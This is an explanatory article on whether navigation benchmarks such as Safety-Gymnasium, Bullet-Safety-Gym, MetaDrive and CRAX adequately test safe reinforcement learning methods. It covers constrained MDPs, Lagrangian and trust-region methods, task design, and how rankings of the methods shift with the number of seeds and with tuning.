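# Are navigation benchmarks an adequate test of safe reinforcement learning?

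## What is a safe reinforcement learning benchmark supposed to show?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, which is higher when the action helped with the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the task from reset to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Training also depends on chance, for instance in the network's starting weights and the actions the agent happens to try. A number called the training seed fixes these random choices for one training run. Training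 the same method with ten seeds gives ten different policies, and some may be much better than others.

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which can do damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced an early benchmark, gives the example of a factory robot arm that at first flails at random while people work nearby. Safe reinforcement learning tries to train agents that do the task while keeping harm below a limit, either in the finished policy or throughout training as well. Researchers mostly test their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with agreed scores. Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive are the usual choices. In their typical task, a robot or car heads for a goal and is penalized for touching hazards. The scores are useful only if a better score is evidence of a safer method.

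### A budget for harm

The obvious way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but a designer has no way to work out the right penalty weight before training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and committed large safety violations, while with a weight of 5 it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. OpenAI suggested that the designer of a self-driving car, for example, could choose an acceptable collision rate first, then raise the penalty for collisions until the car meets it.

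The standard formal version of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The simulator charges a cost, separately from the reward, whenever the agent does something that the designer has defined as unsafe. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy and R(π) is its expected return: the average, over many episodes, of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, with rₜ the reward at step t and T the last step. C(π) is the same average for the costs c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T. The number d is the cost budget, the average cost per episode that a policy may incur and still count as safe. Many papers also include a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, and multiply the reward and cost of step t by γᵗ so that later steps count for less.

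*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper that introduced Safety Gym, used the plain sums. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the cost limit d was 25, so a policy counted as safe if on average no more than 2.5% of its steps were unsafe. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer suite that runs on graphics processors, still uses 25.

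Constraints can also cap the probability of a costly episode or the average cost of the worst episodes, but most practical work limits the average cost over all episodes. A more basic objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. Ray and colleagues accept this, but reply that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they can rewards. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. The conjecture is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

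### How methods keep to the budget

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The policy learns to maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current weight on cost. After each batch of episodes the algorithm measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

Here α is a small step size. Suppose λ is 0.5, α is 0.01 and the budget is 25. If the latest policy averages a cost of 45, it is 20 over budget and λ rises to 0.7, so one unsafe step now counts as much as 0.7 units of lost reward. If the cost then drops to 15, λ falls to 0.6. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. PPO-Lagrangian, the field's common baseline, adds this penalty to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular training algorithm that discourages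 large changes to the policy in any one update.

The multiplier λ tends to respond late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that its update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost is back at its limit, by which time λ can be too high. The policy then becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the violations return. They damped these swings by making λ also respond to the current excess cost and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller for λ that includes both earlier updates as special cases. The swings make benchmark results harder to interpret, because a policy's final cost can depend on where in a swing training stopped.

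Trust-region methods aim to keep every policy along the way close to the budget. The best known is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced. At each update CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies. It looks for the highest estimated reward among policies whose estimated cost is at most d and whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most a small amount δ, which marks out the "trust region". It also computes the penalty weight afresh each time, so no old overspending lingers in it. If the policy has gone over budget and the trust region offers no way back within it, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. The paper proves that an exact update from a policy within budget leads to an expected cost of at most

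d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action shifts the expected future cost. This is a loose promise. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400. The working algorithm also relies on approximations, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, note that these occasionally lead to bad updates.

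A safety filter checks each of the policy's actions and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe its parts as a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback policy at the edge of the safe region, which interferes little but can make the motion jerky. Others pick the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Both kinds need information that a Lagrangian method doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which presents an early form of the idea, says its main downside is that it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

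Filters can also aim at a stricter target than the CMDP. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) require a failure probability of exactly zero, because a policy can stay within an average budget and still, on rare occasions, fail catastrophically. They prove that an agent can train behind a perfect filter, one that steps in only when an action would leave the largest possible safe region, and still approach the best performance that any safe policy can reach. On representative Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they observed no violations during training. However, if the limit on average cost is 25, an agent with no violations and an agent with an average cost of 24 both count as safe.

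### Why OpenAI built Safety Gym

By 2019 there were many such methods and no good way to choose between them. Ray and colleagues complained that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures. Some compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Others counted how often the agent entered a forbidden state during training. A claim of progress in one paper was therefore little help in judging a method from another.

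Safety Gym supplied 18 navigation tasks with hazards, nine without hazards for debugging, and a shared scoring method. Researchers were to report the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Any policy over the cost budget ranks below every policy within it. Between two policies within budget, one beats the other if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. The cost rate is included because OpenAI expected simulators to be inadequate for complex systems and human interaction, so more training would have to happen in the real world, where mistakes made while learning do harm. Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate is imperfect because a training run with violent swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

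In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian baseline. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the opposite on the 18 tasks of the new Safety Gym benchmark. They measured how far each method exceeded the constraint limit, as a percentage of the excess for PPO trained without constraints. The figure was 59% for CPO and 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian. But PPO-Lagrangian gave up far more task performance, keeping 24% of PPO's return, compared with 78% for CPO.

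The shared suite revealed the reversal, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the tasks. Ray and colleagues inferred that their tasks were harder than those CPO had been tested on before. But they also left out a learned failure predictor that had helped CPO in 2017 (though CPO had come close to the limit without it), tuned the settings by hand, and trained each method with only three seeds per task.

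OpenAI hoped that researchers would come to measure safety as routinely as performance, and that developers and perhaps governments would build such measures into their tests and standards. The suite depended on a software library that lost support after 2021, and Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended it as Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues call this successor the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control, meaning tasks where actions are quantities such as motor forces. The choices OpenAI made in 2019 therefore still affect what a typical paper in the field reports.

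### What an adequate benchmark has to do

Four conditions have to hold before a table of scores can support the claim that one method is safer than another.

A benchmark must have discriminating power, meaning that it reliably gives different scores to methods that differ in safety. The differences between methods in the results table must be larger than chance alone would produce. A benchmark fails this test if method A beats method B under seeds one to three and loses to it under seeds four to six. More seeds help, but not if the task truly gives the same score to a safer method and a more reckless one.

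A benchmark should be neither too easy nor too hard for current methods. Tomilin and colleagues designed their suite so that these methods could make some progress but not solve it at once. Ray and colleagues had checked whether tasks were too easy by running PPO without any constraint. If an agent that ignores cost still stays within the budget, the task requires no trade-off between reward and safety. At the easiest level of CRAX, unconstrained PPO stayed within the budget on two of eight tasks, and on one of them it earned the highest reward of any safe method. Safety Gym has examples of tasks that were too hard. On its six constrained tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept nearly all of its cost within the budget but earned 0% of unconstrained PPO's return, to the nearest percent, a result that a robot that had learned to stay still might have matched.

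A better score must also mean a safer policy. Designers use cost to approximate harm, and the budget applies to average cost, so two policies with equal scores can behave very differently. For example, one car might brush a hazard for 20 steps in every episode, while another drives 49 clean episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fiftieth inside a hazard. Both have an average cost of 20 per episode, so a benchmark that reports only this average gives them the same safety score.

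Finally, the tasks have to include the conditions that make deployment dangerous. A robot outside the laboratory must find hazards with imperfect sensors and cope with situations absent from its training. By default, Safety Gym computes the robot's distance readings from the simulator's own list of objects. It shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, which prevents an agent from memorising one route. However, Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing. A score under these conditions can be a sound measure of how well an agent avoids known kinds of hazard at known distances. The benchmark is inadequate as a test for deployment if a policy with a perfect score cannot avoid obstacles that it has to recognise in camera images.

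## How are the tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive built?

A benchmark designer decides what the agent can observe, what earns reward and what triggers cost, and these decisions determine which kinds of unsafe behaviour can show up in a score. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym mostly put small simulated robots on a flat floor, while MetaDrive puts a car on a road with traffic.

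### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Users combine a robot with a task. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for driving forwards or backwards and another for turning. Car has two separately driven wheels, so even driving straight requires coordinating both. Racecar steers with its front wheels, like a real car. Ant and Doggo have four legs, and a policy for either has to learn to walk as well as navigate. Ant's policy must choose the torque at eight joints at every step.

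Three of the tasks come from the original Safety Gym, and all three involve a series of targets. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked circle, and once it arrives the simulator moves the circle somewhere else. In Button, the robot has to touch whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it pushes a box into the goal circle. In each task, the robot gets a small reward for progress at every step and a bonus for each target reached. The progress reward in Push is for bringing the robot closer to the box and the box closer to the goal.

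All three tasks contain hazards, which are circles on the floor with no physical body. The robot can drive across them, and the only consequence is cost. Other objects are solid. Pillars stay put when the robot hits them, vases are small blocks that it can knock out of place, and gremlins move by themselves. In Button, pressing the wrong button also has a cost. Ray and colleagues chose this mixture because each object poses a different difficulty for the agent. The choice of object also affects how sharply reward and cost conflict, because even an agent that ignores cost has a reason to steer around a pillar, while it can take a shortcut across a hazard.

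Each task has three levels, and level 0 has no costs. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal* says that level 1 of Goal scatters eight hazards over a square 3 metres wide, along with one vase that the robot can hit without a cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a square 4 metres wide, and touching or moving a vase now has a cost. The density of objects to avoid therefore rises from about 0.9 to 1.25 per square metre. When Ji and colleagues trained the Point robot with unconstrained PPO, its average cost per episode was 48 at level 1 and 159 at level 2. Level 2 also adds hazards and gremlins in Button, and hazards and pillars in Push.

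Circle has no target to reach. The robot earns the most reward by driving fast around a circle, but parts of the circle lie outside the permitted area. With the centre of the circle at the origin, a robot at position (x, y) with velocity (vₓ, v_y) receives

reward = (x·v_y − y·vₓ) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − ρ|)

cost = 1 if |x| > L, otherwise 0

where ρ is the radius of the circle and L is the distance from its centre to the edge of the permitted area. The top of the fraction is large when the robot moves quickly around the centre. The bottom grows as the robot strays from the circle, which lowers the reward. The best safe path runs straight along the boundary wherever the circle would leave the permitted area. Since L is a fixed setting, a policy can learn where the boundary is once and reuse that knowledge in every episode.

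In the velocity tasks, the agent controls a standard MuJoCo body, such as Ant, Humanoid or HalfCheetah, and earns reward for moving forward. There are no obstacles or targets. Each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1. For a body that moves in a plane, the speed is √(vₓ² + v_y²). Going faster earns more reward but eventually exceeds the limit, so an agent that ignores cost exceeds it nearly all the time. In the Ant version, unconstrained PPO was over the limit for an average of 944 steps per episode.

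Ji and colleagues used a budget of 25 in every task, which is lenient in some tasks and strict in others. The cost of unconstrained PPO was 1.9 times the budget for Point on level 1 of Goal, 16 times for Car on level 1 of Button, and 38 times for Ant in the velocity task. To count as safe, a method has to remove about half of the unconstrained cost in the first task and 97% in the last.

The suite also has camera tasks, tasks for several agents, and tasks in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball while keeping one finger's joints within set angles.

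### What the robot's lidar detects

By default, Safety-Gymnasium uses pseudo-lidar, an imitation of lidar described on its documentation page *Objects*. A real lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, whereas the simulator looks up objects in its own list. For hazards, for example, it checks which ones are in range and writes a value for each into a ring of 16 slots around the robot, each covering 22.5 degrees. Goals, hazards and vases have separate rings, which makes 48 lidar values for level 1 of Goal. The Point robot adds 12 values from its body sensors, which measure acceleration, velocity, rotation and the magnetic field in three dimensions each. The policy therefore receives 60 numbers per step.

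The lidar values run from 0 to 1, and the range in Goal is 3 metres. The documentation gives the formula

reading = D / D_max

where D is the distance to the object and D_max is the range. However, the same page describes display lights that get brighter as the robot approaches an object, which would fit a reading that rises with closeness. Under either convention, an object 1.5 metres away gives a reading of 0.5.

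This sensor gives the policy readings already sorted into goals, hazards and vases, which leaves the policy little perception to do. The simulator checks only an object's type and range, so a pillar can't hide a hazard behind it. A real laser scanner sweeping level with the floor would miss the hazards, since they have no height. Safety-Gymnasium can also trace rays through the scene, which is closer to how a real lidar works, but according to the documentation this makes the tasks significantly harder.

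The documentation also describes the observations as realistic because they are local, with no map of the whole scene. That is true in principle, but level 1 of Goal places its objects in a square as wide as the lidar's range, so a robot near the middle can detect all of them.

### One episode of PointGoal

PointGoal1 combines the Point robot with level 1 of Goal. At the start of an episode, the simulator places the robot, the goal, the eight hazards and the vase at random, keeping a minimum distance between them, and points the robot in a random direction. Suppose the goal is 1.5 metres straight ahead, with a hazard 40 centimetres wide exactly halfway to it. The goal ring then has a reading of about 0.5 in its forward slot, the hazard ring has a non-zero reading in the same direction, and the body sensors register that the robot is standing still.

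The policy turns the 60 numbers into two, each between −1 and 1. One sets the forward or backward force and the other sets how fast the robot turns. The simulator moves the robot and calculates the progress reward

rₜ = β(D_last − D_now)

where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step, and β is a scale factor. If β is 1 and the robot gets 2 centimetres closer, it earns 0.02. If it moves 2 centimetres away, it loses 0.02.

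At that speed, a robot that drives straight on enters the hazard after about 28 steps and spends 20 steps crossing it. Each step inside the hazard has a cost of 1, so the crossing has a total cost of 20. The robot still earns a reward of 0.02 per step while crossing, because the reward does not depend on hazards. Crossing at twice the speed would halve the total cost, since the simulator counts steps inside the hazard, not entries.

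A detour yields just as much progress reward in total. The distance after one step is also the distance before the next, so the intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are added up. The total is β times the difference between the starting and final distances, whatever route the robot took. The detour does take longer, but in this layout the shortest way around the hazard adds only about 5 centimetres, which takes three extra steps. A real policy would need somewhat more, because the robot has momentum and has to leave a margin.

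In the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, the robot reaches the goal when its distance from the goal's centre is no greater than the goal's radius. It then receives the bonus, the simulator moves the goal, and the robot continues among the same hazards until step 1,000. Safety and reward conflict because every step spent on a detour leaves one fewer for reaching further goals. With a budget of 25, the robot could cross one such hazard in every episode and still count as safe, but two crossings per episode would exceed the budget.

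Trained policies lose more return than this geometry suggests they need to. Ji and colleagues report an average return of 26.3 for unconstrained PPO on PointGoal1. The best return within the cost budget was 19.0, or 72% of PPO's, at an average cost of 22.9. It came from TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds the adaptive cost penalty to TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO. Part of the gap could come from crowded layouts, where a safe route has to wind around several hazards.

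### Bullet-Safety-Gym

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) is a similar suite built on PyBullet, a free physics engine. Most existing frameworks depended on proprietary software, including MuJoCo, which was about to become open source when the report came out. The suite combines four agents with four tasks to make 16 environments. The agents are a Ball that the policy can push in any direction, a Car controlled by target wheel speed and steering angle, a Drone with four rotors, and an Ant with four legs. There are no numbered levels, so much of the variation in difficulty comes from the agents.

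Reach is the closest match to Goal. The agent moves to a series of goal zones and incurs a cost for touching obstacles, some of which are solid. It detects the obstacles with 24 simulated laser rays and may also receive information such as the distance to the goal. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), which tests a method on environments from all three suites, describes the Car version as having eight flat puddles and one box that travels in a circle.

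Circle works much as it does in Safety-Gymnasium. In Run, the agent earns reward for running down an avenue between two boundaries. It can pass through the boundaries, but it incurs a cost for crossing one or for exceeding a speed limit. Gronauer notes that policies in Run tend to exceed the cost budget after a few updates, so a method has to reduce costs sharply early in training. A fourth task, Gather, rewards the agent for collecting apples and gives it a cost for touching bombs.

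The budget is usually 25, but it varies by task and robot. Run and Circle use 25 for every robot, but their episodes last 250 steps for Ball, 500 for Car and Drone, and 1,000 for Ant. If each unsafe step counts as 1, Ball can be unsafe in 10% of its steps and Ant in 2.5%. Reach has a budget of 25 for Ant and 10 for the other robots. Gather has a budget of 0.2, which allows about one bomb in every five episodes if each bomb counts as 1. Later papers sometimes use different values. Tetteh and Fleming trained on the Car version of Reach with a budget of 25, so a policy that met their limit could have exceeded Gronauer's limit of 10.

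Each reset shuffles the layout but keeps the number and types of obstacles the same. Tetteh and Fleming found no working way to fix the random seed for these layouts, so they couldn't test two policies on the same layouts. Instead, they ran 200 episodes for each trained policy.

Unlike Ray and colleagues, Gronauer evaluated only the finished policy, not the cost accumulated during training. Gronauer reasoned that crashes in a simulator do no harm as long as the policy is safe by the time it controls a real robot.

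### MetaDrive

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) argued that existing driving simulators relied on fixed maps and hand-written traffic rules, and so offered far too few situations for training and testing. Their alternative, MetaDrive, automatically builds maps from different types of road block and places other vehicles on them at random, according to its documentation page *Environments*. It can produce unlimited scenarios this way, and researchers can hold some out for testing. MetaDrive can also import real traffic data. One of its five ready-made environments is for safe reinforcement learning.

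In MetaDrive, the agent controls a car that has to reach a destination. It can observe the road through lidar, camera images or a top-down map. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page describes a reward with three parts. At each step, the car earns reward for the distance it covers along its lane and for its speed as a fraction of the 80 km/h maximum. When the episode ends, a final reward replaces these two, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle or object.

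Crashing and leaving the road also trigger cost, so one accident can both lower the reward and add cost. With MetaDrive's standard reward, an algorithm that ignores cost can still learn to avoid some crashes because they lower its return. In Safety-Gymnasium, by contrast, the reward for Goal contains no information about hazards.

Tetteh and Fleming point out that the cost stays at zero until a collision, so it gives no direct warning as the car approaches a barrier. After that it can rise quickly. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than 100, four times their budget of 25. In their hardest setting, 31.6% of the episodes driven by policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian were catastrophes. Costs that high suggest that an episode often continues after the first crash.

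Researchers set the difficulty mainly through the length of the road and the amount of traffic. Tetteh and Fleming used three settings:

| Setting | Traffic density | Road blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 5 |
| Hard | 0.35 | 7 |

Both quantities rise together, so a difference between Easy and Hard could come from either. Another paper could define "hard" differently. The same road can also vary in difficulty between episodes, because MetaDrive can redraw the traffic at every reset. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic during evaluation to avoid this.

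### How much of this is navigation?

Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Safe Navigation* defines navigation broadly, as tasks in which the agent's aim usually involves either a position or a pattern of movement. Circle fits this definition, although it has no destination. Ji and colleagues tested single robots in 46 environments: 30 versions of Goal, Button or Push, 10 versions of Circle, and 6 velocity tasks. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, only the four versions of Reach require the agent to reach a series of goals, though Gather also involves moving towards objects. MetaDrive's driving tasks all have a destination.

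| | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Wheeled and legged robots | Ball, car, drone, ant | Car |
| Goal-reaching tasks | Goal, Button, Push | Reach | Driving to a destination |
| Other main tasks | Circle, velocity | Circle, Run, Gather | None |
| Obstacle sensing | 16 pseudo-lidar values per object type | 24 laser rays | Lidar, camera or top-down map |
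| Causes of cost | Hazards, contact, boundaries, speeding | Obstacles, bombs, boundaries, speeding | Crashing, leaving the road |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps in Goal | 250 to 1,000 steps | Varies |
| Cost budget | 25 | 25, 10 or 0.2 | 25 in Tetteh and Fleming |
| New at each reset | Positions of robot, goal and obstacles | Layout | Road and traffic |

Good results on Circle, Run or the velocity tasks are evidence that a method can keep cost close to a chosen number, but weak evidence that it can find and avoid obstacles, because the boundaries and speed limits stay the same from one episode to the next. The tasks used in a paper do not always match the danger it describes. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) introduces a method that gives the policy an incentive to stay below the cost limit before reaching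 it. The paper illustrates the idea with a robot that has to get to the far side of a pond without falling in, but its experiments include a comparison with eight other methods on the velocity tasks, which contain no such hazard.

Recent work still uses all three suites (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). Research on offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, also uses them. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested their method on DSRL, a collection of datasets recorded from the three suites.

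## Do method rankings hold up across training runs, tuning and tasks?

Each entry in a results table usually comes from a few training runs with one choice of settings. If a few more runs or a different setting would change the methods' ranking, the table is weak evidence about which method is safer.

### The rankings published with Safety-Gymnasium

In 2023, Ji and colleagues compared eight safe methods and unconstrained PPO on their 46 single-robot tasks. First-order methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian, adjust the network in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest. Second-order methods, such as CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, also estimate how strongly each adjustment changes the policy, and use that estimate to set the size and direction of the update. They concluded that second-order methods did better than first-order methods on navigation tasks but earned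 less reward on velocity tasks.

Their level 1 results suggest that second-order methods' lead in navigation came from particular tasks. Here, the winner of a task is the safe method that earned the highest reward while staying within budget. Second-order methods won all ten Goal and Push tasks. On Circle and Button, which also count as navigation, first-order methods won eight of the nine tasks in which any method stayed within budget. First-order methods also won five of the six velocity tasks.

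Some of these wins are weak evidence that one method is better. In the Hopper velocity task, the winner's reward was 1,716 and CPO's was 1,713. In PointButton1, only one method stayed within budget, and its reward was slightly below zero. Ji and colleagues wrote that every safe method met the budget on the velocity tasks, but their results include four exceptions. The largest was TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, with an average cost of 60.

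The same method can also score differently in different code libraries. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 1.5 times the budget in Ji and colleagues' library and 0.77 times the budget in OpenAI's. On PointButton1, CPO earned 12% of PPO's reward in Ji and colleagues' library and 70% in OpenAI's, where its cost was nearly twice as high.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for another software library from an overlapping team, gives standard deviations as well as averages. On CarGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 21.7 was within budget, but the standard deviation was 32.1. Its reward was 13.3 ± 9.3. FOCOPS, a first-order method that limits the size of each update, had a reward of 15.2 ± 10.8, and the difference between the two averages is much smaller than either standard deviation. TRPO-Lagrangian had a much higher reward, 27.0 ± 1.8, but its cost of 26.8 was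 just over budget. These standard deviations may combine differences between episodes with differences between training runs, so they don't directly give the uncertainty of each average.

### Wins and safe percentages in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues rebuilt Goal, Push and Circle to run on graphics processors in CRAX (June 2026), and tested them with a Point robot. Their other five tasks use different robots. A humanoid has to move forward under a speed limit in one task and a height limit in another. A six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground, a two-legged robot has to step between hazards, and a robot arm has to reach a target without crossing hazards.

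Each task has three levels. In Goal, level 1 has 12 hazards that the robot can drive through, and level 3 adds eight solid obstacles. In Push, the goal itself moves at levels 2 and 3. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven safe methods with ten seeds for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as in OmniSafe's results. They ran each final policy for 128 episodes and applied the usual budget of 25. The safe method with the highest reward won the task, and PPO was also eligible.

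| Method | How it handles cost | Wins at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Tasks within budget at levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 1, 1, 0 | 25%, 12%, 0% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed weight | 0, 0, 1 | 88%, 38%, 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adapts the penalty weight | 2, 0, 0 | 88%, 100%, 100% |
| PPOPID | Adapts the weight and damps its swings | 0, 0, 1 | 100%, 50%, 88% |
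| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the observation | 1, 0, 0 | 38%, 25%, 12% |
| P3O | Raises the penalty while over budget | 2, 3, 3 | 62%, 75%, 75% |
| FOCOPS | Limits the size of each update | 1, 2, 3 | 75%, 88%, 88% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 1, 2, 0 | 75%, 62%, 38% |

No method dominates. P3O won eight of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it went over budget in more than a quarter of the 24. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget in 96% of them but won only two.

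PPO met the budget in only two level 1 tasks, the humanoid's height task and the two-legged robot's hazard path. According to Tomilin and colleagues, no method exceeded the budget on either task during training, so the methods can be compared there only on reward. PPO-Lagrangian should then train much like PPO, because its penalty weight would stay at its starting value of zero. Yet on the height task PPO earned a reward of 5,230 and PPO-Lagrangian 2,793. Some individual batches of episodes may have exceeded the budget and raised the weight, but a gap this large may have little to do with safety.

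Other wins depend on tiny differences in cost or reward. On level 1 of Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3, but PPO-Lagrangian won because its cost was 24.9 and FOCOPS's was 25.1, just over the cutoff of 25. If the cutoff were 27 for the same policies, four of the 24 wins would go to a different method. On the hardest level of the six-legged task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because the other methods within the cutoff earned 0.0.

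The ranking also depends on whether costs during training count. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four methods went over budget during training at level 1. P3O had the most wins, but it also had the largest total excess on every task except Circle, and its average excess on the humanoid speed task was larger than the budget itself. It would therefore be a poor choice for training on a real robot.

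A method can compare well with another in one suite and poorly in a different one. FOCOPS earned 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward in Safety-Gymnasium's humanoid velocity task, but 9% in CRAX's level 1 version. The speed limits, code and training lengths differ, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

### How many training runs does a comparison need?

Researchers usually describe the uncertainty in an average with a 95% confidence interval. For an average over n training seeds, the standard formula is

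average ± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation across seeds and t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from few runs. The multiplier is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. Very small experiments therefore suffer twice, because t is large and √n is small.

Tomilin and colleagues measured this uncertainty by training every method with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks. They calculated the distance from the average to the edge of the interval as a percentage of the average, then averaged that percentage over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost. The result was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it fell only slowly as they added more.

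Suppose method A has an average reward of 100 and method B has 130. With a margin of 40%, A's interval runs from 60 to 140 and B's from 78 to 182. Three seeds are therefore too few to show that B is better, even though its average is 30% higher.

The number of seeds needed varies by task. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on Push, the six-legged task and the hazard path. A 15% improvement might therefore be detectable on Goal but not on Push.

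A narrow interval can also arise by chance. On Push and the robot arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Those three runs alone would not have shown that the next 17 would vary more. Ray and colleagues' 2019 comparison of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also used three seeds per task.

### One PPO setting reverses the order on Push

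Running more seeds does not make a comparison fair if the settings favour one method. PPO limits the size of each update through a clip setting, ε. Once an update has multiplied a good action's probability by more than 1 + ε, PPO's objective does not reward raising it further. With ε at 0.3, this happens once the action is 30% more likely than before the update.

Tomilin and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for their main results. Their basic PPO settings came from Brax, a simulation library whose defaults suit robots that move without safety constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on three level 1 tasks, using three seeds and 300 million steps. FOCOPS does not use ε, so it has only one result for each task here.

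| Method | Push reward, ε = 0.3 | Push reward, ε = 0.1 | Arm task reward, ε = 0.3 | Arm task reward, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 108.7 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 48.8 | 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 28.9 | 116.4 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | Not applicable | 112.9 | Not applicable |

When the other three methods use a clip setting of 0.1, FOCOPS drops from first to last on Push. On the arm task, its large lead shrinks to a near tie with PPO-Lagrangian and P3O. On Goal, where it led by about 3 points, it falls slightly behind the other methods. FOCOPS won Push at all three levels in the main results, but its win at level 1 probably reflects the clip setting more than any difference in how the methods handle safety.

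A fair comparison also requires tuning FOCOPS. In a separate sweep with 500 million steps, its best reward on Push was 71.2, still below the 81 or more that the others reached in 300 million. Push is also one of the tasks on which results from three seeds had looked more reliable than they were. But chance is unlikely to explain the gains from tuning, because changing the setting from 0.3 to 0.1 roughly doubled or tripled the reward of all three methods, and 0.2 also gave large gains.

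Average cost varied little in these Push experiments. With ε at 0.1, the three methods had average costs of 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9. In most settings, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS ended close to 25 because they use their full cost budget. Comparisons between them therefore mostly measure how much reward each can earn at the same average cost. Under a strict cutoff, though, the small differences in cost still determine which policies count as safe.

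### Why simulation speed matters

Each of these checks multiplies the number of training runs. Testing four methods with five settings each on three tasks takes 60 runs with one seed, or 180 with three seeds. Adding a second difficulty level doubles either total.

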